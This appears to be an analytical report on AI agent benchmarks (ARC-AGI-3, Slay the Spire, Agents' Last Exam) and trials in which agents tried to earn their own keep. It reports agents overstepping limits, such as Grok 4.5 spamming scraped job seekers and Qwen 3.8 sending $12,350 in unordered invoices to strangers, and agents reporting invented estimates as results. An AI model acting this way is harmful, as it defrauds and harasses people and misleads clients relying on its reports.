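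The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. The model learns from its prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has worked out so far.

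The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2.$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The 1.15 cap limits the reward for finding a shortcut. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the fifth has five times the weight of the first.

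Suppose a person needs ten actions on every level of such a game. An agent takes 10 on each of the first two levels, 20 on the third and 40 on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. Its score is

$$\frac{1(1) + 2(1) + 3(0.25) + 4(0.0625) + 5(0)}{15} \approx 27\%.$$

So an agent can finish four levels out of five and still score 27%. Thinking costs nothing, since only moves in the game count.

The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed that level, which leaves out those who got stuck. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two finished it, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games,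 which are easier than the hidden ones.

### From half a percent to 81%

No frontier model scored above 0.5% at launch. The table gives later scores on the hidden games, both in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, and in one that uses the memory features each company built for its own models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Company's own features |
|---|---|---|---|
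| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December results. Fable 5.2's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the set-up. Because the score is so far above 81.2%, Anthropic's own features presumably account for it.

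According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when it had OpenAI's memory features, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more trial and error than people to solve the games. Instead, the leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to play it about as efficiently as a person. This efficiency also matters outside games, because an agent can lose a client or an account with each failed attempt to get past a real obstacle.

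### What the two set-ups measure

In the standard set-up, a model loses its private reasoning after every move. It can still see its past moves and the notes it chose to write, but once this record passes 175,000 characters, the oldest part disappears. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens.

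The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation at first defended the single set-up as the fairest way to compare companies. Since September, the foundation has published both scores.

The gap between them, 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, mostly measures memory. A model may work out a rule and still play badly because it has to work the rule out again at the next move. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with private reasoning switched off and only 17.5% with a little switched on. A possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible notes, which it keeps, while a model that reasons privately loses that work. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting.

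The higher scores are more relevant to an agent that has to support itself, because it can run in whatever scaffold suits its model, and OpenAI sells these features to any customer. But the lower scores show that an agent does worse when it loses track of its own reasoning, and it is more likely to lose track over months than over one short game.

The meaning of the early scores is also disputed. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning, since the model receives each picture as a grid of numbers. If so, scores below 1% understated how well models could adapt, and some of the later gains came from reading grids better. The foundation's paper rejects this because Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game but 97.1% in a scaffold designed for such games. However, that is only one game, and the scaffold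 may have helped the model read the grid.

### The price of learning something new

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score on the 55 hidden games cost $18,817 in computing, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human testers at most about $18 a game, so the model still costs nearly twenty times as much as a person for this kind of learning, even though it needs fewer moves.

Real obstacles may cost less to overcome than the games, which require a model to read thousands of cells every turn. Still, an agent that spent $342 learning a new platform would spend more than the median Remote Labor Index job pays, which is $200. That would be worthwhile only if the agent then did several jobs there before the platform changed again.

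### Scaffolds that people built for the games

A scaffold built specifically for these games can raise scores much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games this way, compared with 13.3% in the standard set-up. A combination of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99.0%.

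Those scores somewhat overstate the models' performance. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

The foundation also found that such scaffolds don't transfer well. It hired researchers to build them around three games and then tested them on all the public games. With a scaffold from Duke University, Opus 4.6 reached its 97.1% on one game but scored 0% on another. A scaffold that includes a strategy for one kind of obstacle is a form of human help, since a person worked out the strategy.

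Newer models need less of it. When the foundation let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, then rules for fighting, then a model of the guards' patrols and a script that compared its predictions with what happened.

All the ARC-AGI-3 scores above 10% in the foundation's table belong to hosted models. DeepSeek, which usually publishes its models' weights, scored 5.8% with V4.1 Flash, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. The table has no score for Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models. An agent that runs its own model to avoid depending on a company may therefore be much worse at adapting.

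Hardware isn't the main constraint. Entries in the foundation's 2026 competition had to run without internet access, on one GPU, within nine hours, and Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.6%. But Tufa Labs built its system for these games. When ARC Prize (2026) awarded an interim prize, it noted that one earlier entrant had found that even results on the public games didn't reliably predict results on the hidden ones.

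### A commercial game with one life

Epoch AI tests models on *Slay the Spire*, a commercial strategy game in which the player collects cards and uses them to fight a series of enemies. One defeat ends the run. The model has to click on the screen as a person would and play for long stretches without help.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

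| Setting | GPT-6 Astra | Top human players (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| *Slay the Spire*, basic difficulty | 98% | |
| *Slay the Spire*, hardest difficulty | 17% | 85% |
| *Slay the Spire 2*, hardest difficulty | 35% | 95% |

GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its runs on the original's hardest difficulty, slightly more than Astra, and the other models won almost none.

The original game is nearly ten years old, so the models' training data included a lot about it. To check how much this helped, Epoch AI tested the models on the sequel, released in 2026. They still played reasonably well, so their success didn't come only from prior knowledge. Astra scored higher on the sequel, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so the higher score doesn't mean Astra plays the sequel better.

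The fall from 98% to 17% matters for an agent with little money. A player who wins almost every ordinary run can still lose most runs on the harder setting, which leaves less room for mistakes. An agent with only $50 has little room for mistakes too.

### What the games leave out

ARC-AGI-3 requires an agent to discover its goal, but the designers chose that goal, made sure that people could reach it, and confirm success by moving the agent to a new level. Nobody has done this for an agent that loses demand for its work. It can cut its prices, switch to other work or wait for demand to return, but perhaps none of these will save it.

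Models are weaker on open-ended problems like these. On 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, the leading hosted models did best at well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or judge what a result meant. One of these models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% on the ARC games that same autumn.

Feedback in a game is also immediate, whereas in business it can take weeks. Suppose a freelancing agent normally wins one bid in twenty. The chance that it loses $n$ bids in a row by bad luck is $0.95^n$. After 20 losses that chance is still 36%, so the agent has little reason to think anything has changed. The chance drops below 5% only after 59 losses. At five bids a day, the agent would need about twelve days to become fairly sure that something had changed, and it still wouldn't know whether the platform had changed its ranking, rivals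 had cut their prices or clients had stopped posting jobs.

The rules of these games also stay fixed while the agent learns them, but people react to what the agent does. The Wall Street Journal's reporters argued with their shopkeeper agent, and CAPTCHA designers wrote new puzzles when agents solved the old ones. Qu and colleagues expect platforms to respond to self-supporting agents in the same way.

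### Learning from experience

A game also ends before the player has much to remember. GPT-6 Astra kept careful notes in its own shorthand during a game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves came next. A self-supporting agent has to keep lessons for months and decide which still hold.

One approach is to store the complete history of what a model saw and did, and let the model search it with code. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the foundation's 2026 paper prize with a system that does this. Unlike a summary, a full record keeps details that seemed unimportant at the time, but the model still has to think of looking for them.

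Other systems learn through test-time training, adjusting their model's weights on a puzzle's examples before answering. This method reached 53.5% in the foundation's 2024 competition on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles. The 2025 winner also used it and scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The winning score on that test was 91.25% in 2026, and Faisal attributes the year's progress partly to systems that adapt during the test.

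Those puzzles come with correct worked examples, but an agent's own records may contain mistakes. If an agent has saved a revenue total calculated from only half the rows, training on its records would build that mistake into its weights, where it is much harder to find than in a file.

Even accurate memories can hurt an agent's performance. OpenAI notes that a model can do slightly worse as its context window, the text it has in front of it, fills up. An agent's changes to itself may also break something that used to work. To guard against this, Qu and colleagues propose that the agent monitor its profits, failures and bans, test each proposed change in a sandbox, and reverse the change if results get worse.

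They report no experiment showing that this works, and slow feedback would weaken it. Suppose a change to the freelancing agent's sales pitch cuts its success from one bid in twenty to one in forty. The agent would need roughly 400 bids to have a good chance of telling this apart from bad luck. At five bids a day, that would take 80 days. A sandbox wouldn't help much, because it contains no real clients. Trials that run for months, such as the twelve-week *OpenLife* trial, are a better place than games to look for lessons that last.

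### Is novelty solved?

In May 2026, when the best scores were still below 1%, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described the games as requiring agents to handle novelty and ambiguity, plan, and adapt, as real-world tasks do. Six months later a model scored 100%. If the description was right, agents can now handle most unfamiliar situations, and what remains is to give them good memory and make them cheaper.

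By September, however, the foundation was writing that ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and closed-ended goals and doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The foundation is right about the games, and it had said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence. The change may still look like an attempt to raise the standard, because it came after a model had beaten the test.

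The games may also have become less novel. Each hidden game was new to the models, but every AI company has known since March what this kind of game looks like. The foundation warns in its paper that developers can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on them, and it suspects that this happened with its earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the correct code for the puzzles' colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code. To guard against this, the foundation made the hidden games unlike the public ones. Practice on similar games could explain part of the rise, but not the part that came from changing two settings on the same model.

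Learning an unfamiliar system that has a fixed goal and gives quick feedback is **partly solved** as of December 2026, and close to largely solved for the best hosted models. These models succeed the first time they encounter such a system, without human help, so only the simplified setting keeps the grade from being higher. Similar results on real websites and software that the models had never seen would raise it.

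Open-ended adaptation, in which the agent must notice that its circumstances have changed and choose a new course, is a **bottleneck**. The evidence for this grade is thinner and mostly indirect. The models in Epoch AI's tests fell short on the tasks that needed judgment. Project Vend's shop recovered from its early losses only after people changed its software and model. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas. A test of open-ended adaptation would also have to run for months, with rules that change partway through without warning.

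## Trials in which agents had to support themselves

Some developers have tested agents directly by putting them on the open internet with a little money and leaving them to earn more. The best documented of these trials, OpenLife, ran six agents for about twelve weeks in spring 2026. Its researchers report one sale to a stranger, for $5.

### OpenLife

Masumori and colleagues work on artificial life, which means building systems that behave like living things. They wanted an agent's survival to depend on what it did, so their scaffold charged every model call against a fixed balance of $600, and the agent would stop when the money ran out. The first agent, sami, started on 27 March 2026, and the other five joined later. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4 26B, a small model on local hardware.

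None of the agents earned enough to keep going before the $600 ran out. The researchers kept them running, and from 9 May gave each one an allowance of $15 a day. The sale came in mid-June, on day 85, six days after sami listed a short book of its essays on a payment platform. sami noticed the sale about a day later. The $5 it brought in was a third of a day's allowance.

One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another, sami, wrote a blog and built a small game, but hardly anyone paid for any of it.

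#### What people did for the agents

People created the accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents asked for. A seventh agent, which was not trying to support itself, applied some of the code changes under human supervision. The researchers also kept adding tools and memory functions during the run.

The agent sami probably survived because the researchers made an early change to how often its scaffold woke it. At first the scaffold woke it every five minutes, and each time sami found nothing to do, spent a few cents and went back to sleep. *What Happens When You Give an AI Agent Freedom and $600* (sami openlife, 2026), the agent's own account, reports that this used up 85% of its budget in the first two days. An agent that buys tokens is cheap to keep idle only if its scaffold rarely wakes it. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

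The biggest intervention was a change to the agents' instructions. OpenLife runs on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform whose standard prompt told the agents that they were personal assistants and should not pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. For about the first month, sami was supposed to earn its living under this instruction. In late April the researchers deleted the clause and told the agents that they were artificial life living in the real world. The share of activity that the agents started themselves then rose steeply, but their income did not.

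#### Two causes of the shortfall

Masumori and colleagues give an internal and an external cause. The internal cause is that the agents weren't yet good at sustained work that nobody had assigned. They write that a model that competently solves assigned problems is "markedly weaker" at finding the problems it needs to solve to keep running. They suggest splitting the agent into two layers, with the upper layer setting concrete tasks for the lower one to solve.

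The external cause is that agents have almost no way to earn money online, because sign-up pages, phone codes and CAPTCHAs are designed for human users. In sami openlife's *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (2026), for example, the agent lists four pieces of code it submitted for bounties worth $375. By day four the page offering the bounties had disappeared. Later the blogging site dev.to banned the agent, the Japanese site Zenn suspended it, and a marketplace for agents rejected every bid it made.

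The paper can't show how much each cause contributed, because the researchers changed the scaffold, prompt and funding during the same run. They acknowledge that it was not a controlled experiment. They report that the internal problem shrank as the scaffold improved while the external one remained, but neither finding is visible in the agents' earnings.

### Two sets of accounts for one agent

sami published its own figures, and they don't match the paper's. samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* describes an agent on a budget of $30 a day. The $2,370 is exactly 79 times $30, so it is probably the daily budget multiplied by the number of days and not a total of actual bills. On the paper's figures, sami would have had $600 up to 9 May and about $540 in allowance from then to day 79, or $1,140 altogether. That is less than half of what the post reports. The paper is the safer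 source for what the agent received, but neither document gives an itemised bill.

The post and the paper also differ on income. The post reports $50 in the second week from a single client, for a software bot, while the paper calls the $5 book sale in June the first income that an agent earned on its own, outside any task the researchers had assigned. Both can be true if the researchers or people close to them arranged the $50 job. There is some reason to suspect this, because sami openlife's *I Got a Job at an AI Company* reports that on day six the agent joined Their Inc., where the paper's lead author is also a member. The post doesn't identify the client, so this is a guess.

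Counting both payments, sami had earned $55 by day 85, less than 5% of the roughly $1,200 it had cost to run. In another post, samiopenlife accepts reviewers' main criticism of a paper it had submitted, which was that someone else pays for its calls to the model.

### How far $600 would have gone

An agent had to earn little to cover an allowance of $15 a day. One accepted project at the Remote Labor Index's mean price of $600 would have covered 40 days, and one at the median price of $200 would have covered 13. Twelve weeks cost $1,260, so an agent needed just over two projects at the mean price in that time to cover its allowance.

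Those projects would have been hard for the models available at the time. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model than the Sonnet 4.6 that sami used, completed 4.2% of the projects on the index. At that rate, an agent would have had to attempt about 50 projects to get two accepted. Fable 5.2, which completed 41.3%, would need to attempt about five. The agent would also have to pay for its attempts out of its allowance. An attempt that reached the $50 spending cap the testers used in July would use more than three days of allowance, though agents in the 2025 tests spent only $2.34 on average.

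sami rarely got far enough for any of this to matter. It had one client in 79 days, so a model that did better work would have had almost no orders to do it on.

### Agents with bank accounts

Agents can fail to earn money even after people open accounts for them. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs, a company that tests agents by letting them run businesses, opened the accounts for one agent and gave it an unlocked computer, $350 and a working iPhone app with 61 users. After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the agent had spent about $100 of the money. The company puts the total loss at $447, which presumably includes the cost of the model.

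In the larger trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each got a computer, a bank account with $300 in it, a Stripe account for taking payments, an email address and a browser that could get past CAPTCHAs. The agents were told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Together they spent about $360 of the money and used about $2,800 worth of model calls. The company counted their revenue as zero, excluding $5 that one agent had paid itself.

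The agents found things to sell but no buyers. Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite résumés and collected hundreds of email addresses from a public thread of job seekers, one of whom complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Qwen 3.8 sold reviews of software code. When email services cut it off for sending too much, it invoiced 50 strangers a total of $12,350 for work they had not ordered, because the payment company would email the invoices itself. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled the invoices. Most of the other agents chose to sleep more than half the time, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row.

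These results count against the external explanation, at least in its simple form. Agents on newer models than OpenLife's sold nothing, even though identity and payment were taken care of. They lacked customers who knew and trusted them, and 2,797 emails did not bring them any.

### The AI Village

Sage, the organisation behind the website AI Digest, has run several agents together since 2025 in a project called the AI Village. Each agent has its own computer, they share a chat room, and the public can watch. Sage pays for the models, so the agents never needed income to keep running, but some of the goals it set them involved raising money.

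In Sage's first trial, four agents raised $2,000 for charity in 30 days (Tekofsky, *Season 1 Recap*). Sage repeated the exercise a year later with much stronger models and a similar number of hours, and they raised $510. Viewers had been the main source of donations, and *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to people being less excited to follow along. Viewers could also join the chat and help the agents in 2025, but not in 2026. The newer agents did more impressive work, including a promotional video, but aimed most of their publicity at other AI agents. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

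Those two drives show that income can be a poor measure of an agent's ability. It fell by three quarters while the models got better, because it depended on how many people found the agents interesting.

The agents have also sold goods. In summer 2025 Sage told four of them to open online shops for printed clothing and promised nothing to the winner except the win. The final figures in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) were:

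| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |

That is $255 of profit in about three weeks, before the cost of the models. A member of Sage's staff lent his details for the identity checks, according to Gemini 2.5 Pro's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. Most of the T-shirts were on sale in only one size because the agents had misunderstood the shop software. o3 also believed it had no orders when it had eight, so it would have been planning from wrong accounts if it had been living on that income.

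### Conway's Automaton

The developer Sigil Wen designed a scaffold for agents that pay their own costs and released it as open-source software in February 2026. Conway Research's *Automaton* describes how it works. On its first run, the program creates a cryptocurrency wallet and uses it to sign in to Conway Cloud, a service that sells servers and model calls for stablecoins and does not require a human's account. As the balance falls, the agent switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops tasks that can wait. It stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent that does well can start a copy with its own wallet. The built-in rules forbid spam and fraud and require the agent to accept shutdown rather than harm anyone.

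The design deals sensibly with two problems that hurt the OpenLife agents, idle costs and account checks, but it doesn't help an agent find customers. When Blockworks' *Thursday links* reported on the first agent, its wallet held 42.17 USDC (about $42), less than three days of an OpenLife agent's allowance.

Wen says that thousands of these agents are running, but he was paying for at least some of them. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which he described buying server credits $1,000 at a time, which ran out within minutes, and reaching the limit on his personal credit cards. He was vague about which agents made money, saying they wouldn't want to give away a profitable strategy. That may be true, but there are no published earnings to check.

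According to a report on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, 18,000 agents were registered within days of the launch. Such counts are nearly worthless as evidence. Automaton's agents register under ERC-8004, a public standard for listing agents on a blockchain. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all 173,473 registrations under that standard on three blockchains up to 13 May. Only 15% of those on Base, the blockchain that Automaton uses, had a valid description file that listed at least one service, compared with 3% and 4% on the other two. Good reviews would be little better as evidence, since a fake review typically costs a few cents or less.

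Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected to the whole idea of self-supporting agents, arguing that putting more distance between people and AI leads it to produce "slop" instead of solving useful problems (quoted in ForkLog, 2026). The other trials partly support his view, since agents under pressure to earn mostly produced posts, emails and comments that nobody had asked for.

### Stories that owners and agents publish

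Most reports of self-funding agents are anecdotes posted by the person who set the agent up or by the agent itself. Nobody has audited the figures, and the writer usually benefits from attention.

*I gave my AI agent $50*, a March 2026 post on the forum Indie Hackers, describes the most successful trial. An agent called Earendel set out to earn $750 for a computer of its own, and took in $880 in seven days by selling collections of prompts. Its owner solved the CAPTCHAs, approved its tweets and wrote a Reddit post that drew more than 200,000 views. Buyers chose their own price, with a minimum of $12 for the larger collection and no minimum for the smaller one. The 26 paid sales averaged $34, and one was for $185. People were presumably paying to see the agent get its computer, so a second agent with the same story would earn less.

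The failures were much alike. In *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent*, kai-agent-free (2026) started with about $10 and earned nothing. It found that the few paid jobs on one marketplace for agents were worth $1 to $15 and had 50 to 180 applicants each. *My AI venture sent 240 emails and made $0* (The $200/Month CEO, 2026) describes an agent that got one real reply before its owner shut it down. *A business with nobody at the desk* (Running Unattended) follows an agent with $100 and a target of $10,000 in 60 days, which had sold nothing by the second day. The log also includes a similar business that still showed no revenue after about 200 days.

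The next case is better supported because the client, Bronsdon, wrote it up. He paid the agent $5 for an article and another $3 to extend it. The agent runs on iLands, a platform that charges about a dollar for 1,000 credits, and the agent wrote that it uses between a few hundred and a few thousand credits in a day of work. At those rates, $8 covered between a few days and a few weeks. That is far more than sami managed, but iLands sets the price of credits, so it may not reflect what the agent costs to run. Bronsdon also hired the agent out of curiosity about agents that need money.

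The public hears about only some of the results, good or bad. An agent that buys its own computer makes the news, and so does one that fails completely, but one that covers half its costs for two months probably goes unreported. Some of the accounts are also advertisements. A post by sami about its losses ends with an appeal to buy its essays, and the Running Unattended agent sells a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. Retelling distorts the accounts further. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that five of the OpenLife agents died and only sami survived, but the OpenLife paper describes all six living on an allowance. Companies also choose what to report. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) said that none of the company's shop-running agents had made a meaningful profit, and in June 2026 its co-founder told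 Fortune (2026) that he doubted people could do much better than the current agent.

### The trials side by side

| Trial | Starting money | Duration | Income | Human help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLife, six agents | $600, then $15 a day | About 12 weeks | $5, and perhaps $50 from an arranged job | Accounts, repairs, changes to prompt and code | All lived on the allowance |
| AI Village charity drive, 2025 | Sage paid all costs | 30 days | $2,000 in donations | Viewers helped in the chat | Never had to cover costs |
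| AI Village charity drive, 2026 | Sage paid all costs | Similar number of hours | $510 in donations | No viewers in the chat | Never had to cover costs |
| AI Village shops, four agents | Sage paid all costs | About three weeks | $255 profit on $979 of sales | Identity details | Profit before model costs |
| Bottleneck Labs, one agent | $350 | 24 hours | $0 | Accounts and a working app | Lost $447 |
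| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | $300 each | 72 hours | $0 | Bank, payment and email accounts | Lost nearly $3,200 in all |
| Automaton, first agent | About $42 | Since February 2026 | Not published | Wen paid for server credits | Unknown |
| iLands agent (partly anecdote) | Gifts of credits | Not stated | $8 from an outside client | Platform supplied payment links | Working in September 2026 |
| Earendel (anecdote) | $50 | 7 days | $880 | CAPTCHAs, approvals, Reddit posts | Bought its computer |
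| Kai (anecdote) | About $10 | 12 days | $0 | Server and set-up | Still running on prepaid server time |
| Email-selling agent (anecdote) | Not stated | About three weeks | $0 | Set-up | Shut down by its owner |
| Running Unattended (anecdote) | $100 | Day 2 of 60 | $0 | Accounts and a prepaid card | Under way |

### What a failed trial proves

How much a zero means depends on how long the agents ran and what they cost. Suppose an agent lives on $600 jobs that come in at random, on average once every $m$ days. The chance that a trial of $t$ agent-days sees none is

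$$e^{-t/m}.$$

An agent that spends $15 a day breaks even with one $600 job every 40 days. The seven agents at Bottleneck Labs ran for a total of 21 agent-days, so even if they could all get jobs that often, there would be a 59% chance of seeing none. But they lost about $150 a day each, and covering that would take a $600 job every four days. If they could get jobs that often, the chance of seeing none in 21 agent-days would be about 0.5%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that these agents couldn't have covered what they were spending, but hardly any evidence about an agent that spends less and has more time.

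In OpenLife, by contrast, six agents running for twelve weeks would make about 500 agent-days. Even if late starts halved that, agents able to earn $15 a day would have had only a 0.2% chance of not landing a single $600 job. The calculation slightly understates that chance because it ignores the time a new business takes to find its first client, but twelve weeks is a reasonable time for a freelancer to find one.

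A small budget also limits what an agent can try. sami couldn't have afforded the advertising, the long attempts or the second agent acting as a critic, which helped the models in the July freelance tests. OpenLife may therefore understate the models' ability. This matters less for judging whether an agent could support itself, because an agent without a sponsor would also start with little money.

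OpenLife's models were good in spring 2026 but are far behind today's, and none of these trials used Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. A stronger model would do the work better and waste less on mistakes, but there is little evidence that it would help where agents failed for lack of customers. The AI Village's stronger agents raised less money than the weaker ones, and the newer models at Bottleneck Labs sold nothing.

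An agent may also fail to earn because its training or instructions discourage it from seeking resources, rather than because it lacks the ability. OpenLife partly tests this, because the researchers removed the instruction partway through and income stayed near zero. sami had also been bidding for work in its first four days, while the instruction was still in place. Training may still have held the agents back in ways that changing the prompt doesn't affect, though it didn't stop Qwen or Grok from sending invoices to strangers. Trials that forbid spam and fraud, as Automaton's rules do, test only whether an agent can support itself honestly. An agent without such rules might last longer, until its victims complained or a payment company closed its account.

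## Why success on the whole can lag success on the parts

The agents in these trials could write software, run a server and pay from a wallet, yet hardly any covered their costs. This may be partly because an agent that needs ten things to go right can be good at each of them and still fail most of the time.

### Ten steps in a row

Suppose an end-to-end task has $n$ steps, the agent succeeds at each with probability $p$ independently of the others, and any failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the whole task is then

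$$p^n.$$

With ten steps, an 80% success rate per step gives an 11% success rate for the whole. At 95% per step the whole succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time.

The next table shows what happens if the failure rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Success per step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | practically nil |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 80% | 11% |
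| 4 | 90% | 35% |
| 5 | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | 97.5% | 78% |

The component scores improve most in the first three years, when the score on the whole task barely rises. Between years three and five, the whole-task score rises by about 25 points a year, while the component scores gain only ten points and then five. Someone who followed only the component tests would think progress was slowing just as the agent became useful.

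End-to-end trials are also poor at detecting early progress. If an agent's success rate per step rises from 50% to 70% on a task with ten independent steps, its chance of completing the whole task rises nearly thirtyfold, but only from 0.1% to 2.8%. Ten runs of the better agent would still have a 75% chance of producing no successes.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Real steps are seldom independent, mainly because some jobs are easier than others. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of the steps in one kind of job and 65% of the steps in another. A component test with equal numbers of steps from each would report 80%. If every step had an independent 80% chance of success, the agent would complete about 11% of ten-step jobs. But it would actually complete 60% of the easier jobs and about 1% of the harder ones, or 31% of an equal mix. If it could tell the two kinds apart and took only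 the easier jobs, it would complete 60% of the jobs it took.

Dependence between steps can also lower the success rate. In a chain of steps, an agent starts each new step from its own earlier output, which may be passable but hard to build on. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, lists dependencies whose consequences emerge only in later stages as one of the main difficulties of long tasks. A booking site with a badly designed database might work when delivered but fail the first time the client has to refund a customer.

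Retrying helps a great deal if the agent knows that a step has failed. One retry raises a step's success rate from 80% to 96%, and a task of ten such steps then succeeds 66% of the time. In Kraishan's tests with plausible wrong values, the adjusted rate at which agents noticed their failures was only 44%. At that rate, the recovery formula gives a success rate of 87% for each step and only 25% for the whole task.

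An agent may also find a way round a step, as one that is paid in cryptocurrency does with a bank's identity check.

An agent can't complete a task more often than it completes the required step it is worst at. An agent that succeeds at nine steps 99% of the time and at the tenth 5% of the time completes all ten 4.6% of the time. Making the other nine steps perfect would raise that only to 5%, while raising the weak step to 50% would raise it to 46%. A know-your-customer check is close to the extreme case of a step with a 0% success rate, because an agent can't honestly pass one.

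### The gap on Agents' Last Exam

The multiplication can be checked on tests that report both a partial score and a pass rate for the same work. Agents' Last Exam reports both for a wide range of professions. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), led from the University of California, Berkeley, built it from projects that professionals had finished, many of which had taken days or weeks. Engineers turned each project into a task with input files, the software a professional would use and a reference answer hidden from the agent. The agent works on a virtual machine, and in the first tests it had up to five hours.

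Scripts then compare the agent's files with the reference. Most tasks have a gate, a condition the work must meet to earn any credit. For example, a program the agent writes for a cutting machine scores zero if the tool would collide with anything. Otherwise, the score depends on how accurately the machine would cut the part. Partial credit counts towards the average score but not towards the pass rate.

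Partial work received very different scores in two of Claude Opus 4.7's attempts. In one, the agent had to turn a recording of an orchestral piece into printable sheet music, a MIDI file and a screenshot. It exported the MIDI file but apparently not the other two, and scored zero. In the other, it had to simulate plastic flowing into a mould and report the pressures, forces and times. It set up the simulation properly but reported some estimates instead of simulation results, and scored 48%.

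A real client would probably rank these two the other way round. The musician could ask for the missing files, but a manufacturer might make an expensive mould from invented figures. A partial score measures how many checks the work met, which can be quite different from how close the agent came to being paid.

Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard for the current version, which has 122 public tasks. The table shows some of the results from late November 2026. The last column is the average score on the tasks that the agent failed, calculated from the other two columns as $(S-P)/(1-P)$, where $S$ is the average score on all tasks and $P$ is the pass rate.

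| Model | Average score | Pass rate | Average score on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 77.4% | 45.9% | 58% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 43.4% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.1% | 42.6% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.6% | 43.4% | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 63.0% | 35.2% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.4% | 30.3% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 5.7% | 22% |

Gemini 4 Carbon failed 66 of the 122 tasks, but on average it received more than half the credit on those. An agent paid only for complete work would have earned nothing from them. The leaderboard had no entry for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current pass rate may be higher.

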